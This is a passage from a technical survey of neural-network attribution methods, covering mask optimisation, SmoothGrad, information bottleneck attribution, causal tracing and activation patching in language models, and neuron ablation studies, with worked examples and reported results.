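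In the two-region example, a mask large enough for only one region preserves a score of 0.9 in the OR version but 0.1 in the AND version. A mask large enough for both preserves 0.9 in either version. The area at which the score recovers therefore distinguishes the two versions without a penalty on mask area. In the OR version, however, the reported mask still contains only one of the regions, just as a single round of iterative removal finds only one.

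Fong and colleagues state that no smaller mask can reach the target score. This is true only among masks of the permitted smoothness, and only if the optimiser has found the best mask of every size. A later comparison suggests that the masks it finds can fall well short of the best. *What Pixels Are Enough?* kept 10% of the pixels of each photograph, filled in the rest from neighbouring values, and ran the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on the result. The average probability of the class was 23.7% with pixels chosen by the 2019 method, extremal perturbations, and 74.2% with those chosen by the paper's own method, SEAMS. Part of the gap may come from the filling, because extremal perturbations uses blur instead when it searches for a mask.

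Fong and colleagues used the same procedure to test whether more evidence always raises the score. On VGG16, the score rose or stayed level as the area increased for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photographs. They conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The test is lenient because the optimiser chooses the most favourable mask at each size and can avoid parts that would lower the score. It also compares only areas smaller than the one at which a photograph reaches its original score. If that area is 20%, the test compares only 5% and 10%. The result is therefore compatible with examples like the ladybug that the network classified as an eft when a few pixels were restored.

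Fong and colleagues also applied the area constraint inside a network, by masking whole channels. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a GoogLeNet layer were enough to match the original class score.

### Predicting the mask with a second network

Optimising a separate mask for every image is slow, and Dabkowski and Gal argue that it also fits the mask too closely to that image. In 2017 they trained a second network that could produce the mask in a single run and process over 100 images per second.

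Their objective combines preservation and deletion by rewarding a high class score for the kept region and penalising a high score for what remains when that region is removed. It also penalises rough masks and large masks. They trained one predictor for each classifier on 250,000 ImageNet photographs.

At first, the predictor masked whatever object dominated the picture, regardless of the requested class. Dabkowski and Gal therefore requested an absent class in 30% of the training cases and penalised any area the predictor marked in them. They also varied the replacement at random, using a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the predictor couldn't adapt its masks to one filling. Artefacts are still possible, but patterns tailored to a single photograph are hard to produce because the network has to learn a rule that works across many images.

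Combining the objectives discards information that separate masks would have provided, as the two-region example shows. In the OR version, the mask must contain both regions, because a region left out would keep the score at 0.9. In the AND version, it must also contain both, because one region alone scores only 0.1. The combined objective therefore gives the same mask in both versions.

On GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around the predicted masks failed to match the object in 36.9% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 43.1% for masks optimised one by one and 46.3% for a box in the centre. Like the pointing game, this test measures how well a method finds the object. The predictor has an advantage because it contains a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects. It could outline a whole dog even if the classifier relied on only part of the animal.

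Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the predictor may have its own biases. They trained another from random weights on CIFAR-10, and its masks still showed recognisable objects, so the pre-trained part isn't essential for clear masks. The predictor for AlexNet also produced larger regions than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which suggests that the classifier influences the mask. An investigator can test the predicted mask for any photograph by applying it and running the classifier on the masked image, as with an optimised mask.

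### Later versions

More recent methods still search for a mask but restrict it in different ways. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* uses a new objective and new penalties to obtain more detailed masks than those of 2017, and also applies the approach to text.

In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) argue that blurring a low-resolution mask makes it less accurate, and they replace the pixel grid with a single smooth outline that needs only a few numbers to describe. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the outlines placed 81.4% of their weight inside the annotated object for DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, compared with 75.8% for the 2019 masks. On ResNet-50, the 2019 masks did better, with 80.6% against 77.9%. A single outline can't cover a bear and a distant patch of snow without including everything in between,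 but the method also allows several outlines. It combines preservation and deletion, so it has the same difficulty with OR and AND as the trained predictor.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* keeps only the preservation objective, drops the smoothness penalty and relies on much stronger jitter, with random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes. It also restores the penalty on area, which the 2019 method had eliminated. It matches the original output instead of maximising the score, so it no longer favours regions that score higher than the full photograph, as happened in 2019 when about 15% of a porcupine picture outscored the whole.

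Its masks were fairly reproducible. For class probabilities, masks from repeated runs on the same network had a correlation of about 0.84. The correlation between masks for a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was only 0.27, so most of the disagreement came from the networks rather than from chance in the search. The search fills removed areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph, and this filling affects what counts as sufficient. The paper therefore claims only that a region is sufficient in combination with that filling.

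## Injecting noise, 2017 to 2026

Noise was one of the fillings that Fong and Vedaldi tried for their masks, and there it did the same job as grey or blur. Researchers also use noise for quite different purposes, so two maps that both involve added noise may answer unrelated questions. There are four main uses:

- *Filler.* Random values hide a region, like the squares of random pixels that Zhou and colleagues moved across their images.
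- *Local test.* Slight noise on the whole input shows how sensitive the score is to small changes.
- *Limit on information.* Noise inside the network restricts how much each location can pass on to later layers.
- *Corruption to undo.* Noise spoils the input, and the investigator then restores one internal state to see whether the original answer returns.

Noise as a filler raises the same problems as any other replacement value. The other three uses need more explanation.

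### SmoothGrad: averaging derivatives

Maps of raw derivatives usually have bright pixels scattered over the whole picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. They gradually changed a photograph into a version that looked the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot.

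For example, suppose the score for a brightness x is f(x) = x + 0.002 sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.002, but the derivative, 1 + 2 cos(1000x), varies between −1 and 3. The average derivative at 50 random points nearby is usually within about 0.2 of the overall slope of 1.

SmoothGrad applies the same averaging to images:

SmoothGrad map = 1/n × the sum over n noisy copies of M(x + noise)

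Here M is the map of derivatives of the class score, and each copy gets fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues found that setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies changed little.

Vision scientists had already used noise in a similar way to study people. They add new random noise to a picture on every trial, ask the observer whether a target is present, and average the noise separately for "yes" and "no" answers. The difference between the averages shows which parts of the picture influence the observer. This method is closely related to SmoothGrad, because for normally distributed noise, the average of noise × score, divided by σ², equals the average derivative that SmoothGrad estimates. Nobody can compute a person's derivatives, so vision scientists must work from the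 answers, which takes many more trials.

Every noisy copy in SmoothGrad still contains the whole picture, so the method doesn't test what happens when a region is missing. Suppose each region in the two-region example has a strength of 1 and counts as present while its strength is above 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never pushes a strength below 0.5. The score therefore stays at 0.9, the derivatives are zero, and the map is blank in both the OR and the AND version. It would also be blank for a classifier that ignored both regions.

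Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain derivatives or integrated gradients, another derivative-based method. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels might matter to the network's output, in which case a tidier map would be less accurate.

*AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to noise that pushes pixels outside their valid range. Noise pushes a pure white pixel out of range in half of the copies, so SmoothGrad's average includes derivatives for images that could not exist. *AdaptGrad* estimates that this accounts for up to 12.62% of a map.

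### Information bottleneck attribution

Most attribution maps have no unit, so a value of 0.4 is higher than 0.3 but means little else. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) used noise to produce maps in bits, the standard unit of information. Its method, *information bottleneck attribution* (IBA), adds noise to the output of one layer and searches for the smallest amount of information that still lets the network predict the class.

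Let R be a value in that layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over many images. Later layers receive Z instead of R:

Z = λR + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise is normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation as R, which keeps Z roughly in the range that later layers normally receive. The method applies the earlier mask formula inside the network, with noise as the replacement value. Each value in the layer has its own λ, where λ = 1 leaves the value unchanged and λ = 0 replaces it entirely with noise.

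Suppose a value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and is 14 for the current image. With λ = 0.5, Z is 7 plus half of a random number with that same mean and standard deviation, so Z has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1. If no information about R got through, later layers would receive noise with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The more these two distributions differ, the more information gets through.

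The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures this difference and is zero when two distributions are identical. The information that Z carries about R is

I(R, Z) = average over R of KL(P(Z given R), P(Z))

The difficulty is P(Z), the distribution of Z over all possible images, which nobody can compute exactly. Schulz and colleagues replaced it with Q, a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treated the values in the layer as independent. Since the ratio P(Z given R)/P(Z) equals P(Z given R)/Q(Z) divided by P(Z)/Q(Z), taking logarithms and averaging gives

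I(R, Z) = average of KL(P(Z given R), Q) − KL(P(Z), Q)

Schulz and colleagues use the first term on the right as an upper bound on the true information, because a divergence is never negative.

Both distributions in the bound are normal. For normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the divergence is

ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²)/(2s₂²) − 0.5

Here s₁ = (1 − λ)σ, s₂ = σ and m₁ − m₂ = λ(R − μ). If r = (R − μ)/σ is the number of standard deviations by which R differs from its mean, this becomes

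KL = 0.5 × [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] − ln(1 − λ)

In the example, r = 2 and λ = 0.5, so KL = 0.5 × [0.25 + 1 − 1] + 0.693 = 0.82 nats. Nats are units of information based on natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 gives 1.18 bits. A value exactly at its mean (r = 0) would still transmit 0.46 bits, because learning that a value is ordinary also reduces uncertainty about it.

### Fitting the noise to one image

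The program minimises

−ln(probability of the class) + β × (total information)

where β sets the price of information. If it is too high, noise replaces everything and the probability of the class falls to zero.

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of every value in the layer from a sample of images.
2. Set every λ to about 0.993, so that almost everything passes.
3. Make ten copies of the layer's output for the image, add different noise to each, and calculate the objective and its derivatives.
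4. Adjust all the λ values and repeat, for ten rounds in total.
5. Calculate the information for each value, add it up over the channels at each location, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

This requires 100 noisy runs. The program also blurs the λ values slightly, because some layers skip positions and the map would otherwise show a grid. In a picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict λ in a single run, but its maps generally did worse in their tests.

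They compared IBA with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using three tests. The first covers the image tile by tile and scores the maps in much the same way as Pihlgren and Främling's test. The second measures how many of the highest-scored pixels lie inside a box around the object. The third, sensitivity-n, checks whether the importance of randomly removed pixels matches the loss in score. IBA came first in five of the six combinations of test and network. The table shows results for the first test, with 14-pixel tiles, and the second (higher is better).

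| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Grad-CAM × Guided Backpropagation | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Occlusion, 14-pixel patch | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Random map | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The tile results are close, and IBA had an advantage because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings for the best tile score but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested. IBA's lead is much larger in the box test, but like the pointing game, that test only measures how well a method finds the object.

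The fitted noise also changes the network's decisions. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly without noise and 98.4% with noise fitted for the correct class. Schulz and colleagues explain that the noise suppresses evidence against that class. For images the network had originally misclassified, the map therefore shows what could have supported the right answer, but cannot explain the answer the network gave.

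### What zero bits guarantees

Schulz and colleagues guarantee that the network doesn't need information from an area with zero bits to make its prediction. The formula gives zero only when λ = 0, which means later layers receive only noise from that area. If the network still predicts the class, it does so without the area's information.

The guarantee applies to the network with noise added, and Schulz and colleagues state that the network may still use the area when there is no noise. Suppose a network in the OR version gives "polar bear" 0.9 whenever it detects snow, and uses the bear only if there is no snow. On the original photograph, its answer comes from the snow. IBA may still replace the snow with noise and keep the bear, which gives the snow zero bits. The map would correctly show that the network doesn't need the snow, but a reader who concluded that the network hadn't used it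 would be wrong.

A value of zero bits also doesn't mean that adding noise to that area alone would leave the decision unchanged, because the fitted noise affects other areas at the same time. As the ladybug example showed, restoring part of an image can overturn a decision. In practice, λ gets close to zero without reaching it, so the maps contain very small values rather than exact zeros. The guarantee applies to locations in the layer, each of which depends on a wider area of the image. Information from a pixel can therefore reach the classifier through a neighbouring location even if the location directly above the pixel has zero bits.

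### Finding the other sufficient region

Missing one of two sufficient regions matters in medicine, where a doctor wants to see every sign of a disease. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, therefore developed Inverse IBA for chest X-rays. It replaces the marked areas with noise, keeps the rest, and looks for the smallest marked area that destroys the prediction. Its objective is

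β × (information in the marked areas) + ln(probability of the class without them)

The two-region example shows the difference. Suppose that marking a region adds 0.2 to either objective (lower is better):

| Regions marked | IBA, OR | IBA, AND | Inverse IBA, OR | Inverse IBA, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.51 | 0.51 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| One region | 0.31 | 2.50 | 0.09 | −2.10 |
| Neither | 2.30 | 2.30 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

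IBA marks one region in the OR version and both in the AND version, while Inverse IBA marks both in the OR version and one in the AND version. Khakzar and colleagues say that Inverse IBA finds all regions with predictive information. This is true in the OR version, but in the AND version Inverse IBA can leave out a region the classifier needs. The deletion and preservation masks of 2017 differ in the same way.

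In one X-ray from a COVID-19 collection, doctors had rated the severity of disease in six regions of the lungs. IBA marked two regions rated 3, the highest rating, while Inverse IBA marked every region rated 3 and one rated 1. On a larger collection, however, Inverse IBA overlapped less than IBA with the areas experts had marked (0.088 compared with 0.114, where 1 is a perfect match). The best overlap, 0.189, came from a version that keeps only the areas marked at several depths of the network.

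Khakzar and colleagues also compared two networks, one of which had been trained with extra weight on positive cases because they were rare. Their diagnostic scores were nearly equal, at 0.788 for the network with the extra weight and 0.790 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average overlap between their Inverse IBA maps and the experts' markings was low for both, but it was higher for the network with the extra weight (0.065) than for the other (0.024). This suggests that the two networks used different evidence.

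### Pixels, words and time series

IBA maps are blurry because they come from a deep layer with few locations. Moving the noise to an earlier layer would make them sharper, but the normal distribution is a worse approximation there and overestimates the information, so the program adds too much noise. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows an example in which a broom fades from the map as the noise moves towards the input.

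InputIBA starts with an ordinary IBA fit in a deep layer. It then searches for noise on the input pixels that has the same effect on that layer, and uses the result as a starting point for the final pixel mask. In a test of how much of the map lies within the object's bounding box, InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356. One image took 24 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

The change also affects what the bits mean. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive, passing on a pixel adds zero bits if the starting point already lets it through completely. A value of zero bits therefore no longer guarantees that the pixel contained only noise, and their maps show the mask instead of the bits.

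Text raises a similar problem, because a network's internal state for one word also contains information from other words. When Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a recurrent network that judges film reviews, almost every word received a high score. Jiang, Tang and colleagues had better results with the language model BERT in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020). They added noise after the ninth of its twelve layers, then removed the 11% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest scores. For film reviews, the probability of the class fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for LIME. For news articles, both other methods did slightly better than IBA. The results also depended on the layer, and layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores for film reviews.

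A recent method for time series keeps the idea of limiting information but doesn't limit it with Gaussian noise. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, present TimeX++, which keeps or drops each measurement at random. A second network then fills in the series so that it resembles real data. If π is the probability of keeping a measurement, the penalty is

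π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r))

where r is a constant, set to 0.5 by default for attribution maps. The penalty is then zero at π = 0.5, and 0.69 both for a measurement that is always kept and for one that is always dropped. It therefore cannot be read as the amount of information passed on, and the zero-bit guarantee doesn't apply.

TimeX++ did well on data where the researchers knew which measurements mattered. On heart recordings, it scored 0.660 out of 1 for finding them, compared with 0.472 for its predecessor, TimeX. TimeX++ can also try to change the classifier's decision by altering only the marked measurements, which worked for 84.8% of the heart recordings. This is direct evidence that the marked measurements can influence the decision, but it doesn't show that their original values were responsible for it, because the altered values may have introduced new evidence.

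### Corrupting the input and restoring one state

Noise can also help locate a computation inside a network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to find where a language model recalls facts. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens that could come next. It represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which each layer then updates.

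Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The program stores all the internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise, but resets the state of one token in one layer to its clean value. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

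The effect of that state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the embeddings and used ten noise samples per sentence.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points (the paper's appendix implies 6.5). States at the end of the sentence in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

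Each layer of the model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward steps recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention steps recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. For some subjects, an earlier token was decisive, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

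Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts this with inserting a corrupted state into a clean run, which tests whether the clean state is necessary. If A and B in the two-region example are internal states and noise has corrupted both, restoring either one raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 in the OR version. In the AND version, restoring one changes nothing, so causal tracing misses both states there, whereas occlusion misses both regions in the OR version.

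Something like the AND case appeared in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single feed-forward step had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The 6.6 points therefore measure the effect of restoring a group of layers, and don't show that any one of them stores the fact.

### Noise or another word?

Causal tracing also depends on how the investigator corrupts the input. Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise and also corrupted an extra token, and they got similar results as long as the noise was strong enough. But they used noise in every variant, so the results don't show whether a corruption without noise would lead to the same conclusion.

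Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with replacement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. For replacement, they swapped "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", which gives the model an ordinary sentence with a different answer. On 145 pairs of facts, the peak that Meng and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward steps was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. With replacement, it hardly stood out. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

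Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates off-distribution inputs on which the model's usual mechanisms break down. Their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". One part of the model's attention step normally helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. When noise was added to the second "John", this part largely stopped attending to the first, and tracing made it look harmful. It did not look harmful when the second "John" was replaced instead. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend replacement.

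The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can hide everything about the Eiffel Tower, while replacing it with the Colosseum leaves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark. A state that carries only this shared information could help restore the answer after noise but would make no difference after replacement. The two results can therefore differ without either being wrong.

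Both approaches are still in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the noise procedure to four models that fill in missing tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In all four, it found important feed-forward steps at the subject's last token and important attention steps near the answer, much as in GPT-2 XL. This extends the 2022 result to a different kind of model, but the results could agree partly because both studies used noise. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead replaced or misspelled words, and restored all affected positions in a layer at once. It used only changes that kept the number of tokens the same, because each restored state needs a counterpart at the same position in the clean run.

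## Switching off neurons, 2018 to 2026

Causal tracing corrupts the input and tests whether restoring one internal state recovers the answer, whereas *neuron ablation* leaves the input unchanged. The investigator fixes the output of one or more units at a value that doesn't depend on the input, and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. Like occlusion, this tests what is necessary for the classification, but it is applied to units inside the network rather than parts of the input.

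### Lesions in a brain and in a microprocessor

Neuron ablation comes from the study of brain damage. If patients with damage to one area lose one ability, that area was presumably necessary for it. This reasoning is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried it on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

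Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that ran the Apple I and other early computers. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours, then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games when removed.

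Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call one of these transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and none of them specialises in a game. The function a lesion seems to reveal depends on which behaviours the investigator happened to test. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation.

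Even a correct ablation result may explain little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammers. Those that can't display a picture all have damage to the video card. She has correctly found a part that the display needs, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

### What to put in a unit's place

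Switching off a unit requires a replacement value, just as covering pixels does. There are four common choices:

- *Zero ablation* sets the unit's output to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the unit's output for another input, chosen at random.
- *Optimal ablation* uses whichever constant does the least damage.

All four remove everything the unit could convey about the current input, but each puts something different in its place. Suppose a unit's output is between 9.9 and 10.1 for every image, and the next layer computes

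logit for "polar bear" = unit's output − 10 + evidence from other units

where the other evidence is +2 for polar bears and −2 for everything else. With the unit fixed at its mean of 10, the logits are still +2 and −2, so the classifier loses nothing. With the unit at 0, they are −8 and −12, and the classifier never answers "polar bear" again. Zeroing makes this unit look indispensable, although it carries almost no information. Later layers simply expect a value near 10.

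Mean ablation can fail too. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing sets of units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found that setting the units' outputs to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. A likely reason is that these networks turn every negative value into zero, so 0 is an ordinary output that indicates a feature is absent. If a unit outputs 20 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, its mean is 2. After mean ablation, a later unit that responds to anything above 1 would respond as if every image contained the feature.

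Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the effect of the new value, which may point to a different input or contradict the other units. Their example is a classifier that tells two inputs apart through a single component. Without that component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each class a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

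To keep spoofing to a minimum, optimal ablation chooses the constant a that minimises

average over inputs of KL(original output, output with the unit fixed at a)

where KL is the divergence that information bottleneck attribution also uses. There is no formula for the best constant, so the program starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

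Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 components of GPT-2 small, using the same sentences about John and Mary as Zhang and Nanda. The last column of the table shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from swapping the names in the sentence, which changes little else.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with name swap |
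|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the zero value itself. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) is consistent with this. When the researchers cut a language model down to the components needed for one task, they had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. They suggest that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones off-distribution.

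A low loss isn't necessarily the right measure of importance, though, because the best constant, like the mean, depends on the inputs used to find it. If every test photograph showed a polar bear, the best constant would be close to the unit's usual value for polar bears, and removing the unit would barely raise the loss.

### Do selective units matter?

The image-classifier experiments that follow all switched units off by setting their outputs to zero. Units that respond mainly to one class are easy to label and make appealing illustrations, but the first experiments, by Morcos and colleagues, tested whether networks depend on them more than on other units.

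They measured the *class selectivity* of each unit as

(highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit that averages 6 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. The researchers then removed each unit and recorded the increase in the network's loss on test images.

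In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods for understanding networks through highly selective units "may be misleading".

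Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the loss over all classes is the wrong measure. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on either ImageNet or photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the accuracy for each class separately.

One unit in AlexNet's fifth layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 points and for bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing another unit lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points, but that loss could lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

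For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, some large drops will occur by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units. These removals lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than removing single units did. Chance also wouldn't explain why the worst-affected class could often be predicted from a unit's selectivity for each class. A simple model trained to do this on the units of three networks was right for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

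The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found it a good guide to the greatest damage in any one class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none. As with the microprocessor, what a unit seems to do depends on which behaviours one tests, although a scene classifier offers 365 of them instead of three.

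Removing units from a trained network can't show whether networks need selective units, because the network might have learned to work without them if it had been trained differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does seem to matter for learning in the first passes through the training data. These findings don't contradict the bed unit result, because that network relied on the unit even though a network could have learned to recognise bedrooms another way.

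### Twenty units for a ski resort

A classifier rarely depends on a single unit to recognize a class. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

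Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, then tested whether a small set of units could also be enough. They used VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene classes and removed some of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone did on the training images, then removed sets of units and measured the effect on new images. They scored each class by how well the network told it apart from all the others, giving the class and the rest equal weight, so chance is 50%.

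The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

These 20 units are nearly necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Ski resorts were typical of the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units left an accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

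The 53.5% result shows that the network's decision depends on the zeroed units, but the remaining 492 could still contain information about ski resorts that later layers don't use strongly enough. A network that never answered "ski resort" would get exactly 50% on this test, since it would be wrong about every ski resort and right about everything else. Zeroing units that support a class directly lowers that class's score, which may be enough to stop it from ever being the highest.

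### Doubts about object detectors

Bau and colleagues label a unit by comparing the places where it responds most strongly with the outlines of objects, parts and materials. Unit 150, for example, matches airplanes, although nobody had labelled airplanes in the training photographs. Its overlap with the airplane outlines was only 9.0%, but a threshold on the unit's output separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

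Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that labels such as "object detector" overstate what a unit does. They examined a unit in AlexNet that seems to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed Monarchs, and its class selectivity was 0.92. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only those 60 images missed 95% of them, and 72 Monarchs produced no response. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

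That last figure is weaker evidence against the unit than it looks, because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the 721,536 images. A unit that responded to 90% of Monarchs and 10% of other pictures would provide useful evidence, yet more than 98% of its responses would be false alarms. Balanced accuracy ignores how rare a class is, so the airplane unit can score well on it even if most of its responses are false alarms. The butterflies that the unit missed are better evidence for Gale and colleagues. They found similar overlap for the units that best matched buses in three other networks, including a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Buses excited these units more on average, but many other images excited them just as much.

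Gale and colleagues accept the 2018 finding that removing the most selective units hurts classification of the matching classes most. Their explanation is that a unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in one class than in others. The bed unit, for example, may actually respond to wide, soft, horizontal surfaces. Removing it would still make bedrooms harder to classify, so ablation shows which classes depend on a unit but can't confirm that the unit's label is correct.

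### From channels back to the image

A list of important channels doesn't show where the evidence is in a photograph. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, turned unit ablation into an attribution map:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph, note the class score y, and store the map of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Set one channel to zero everywhere, run the later layers again, and note the new score yₖ.
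3. Give the channel the weight wₖ = (y − yₖ)/y, the share of the score that disappeared.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every channel.
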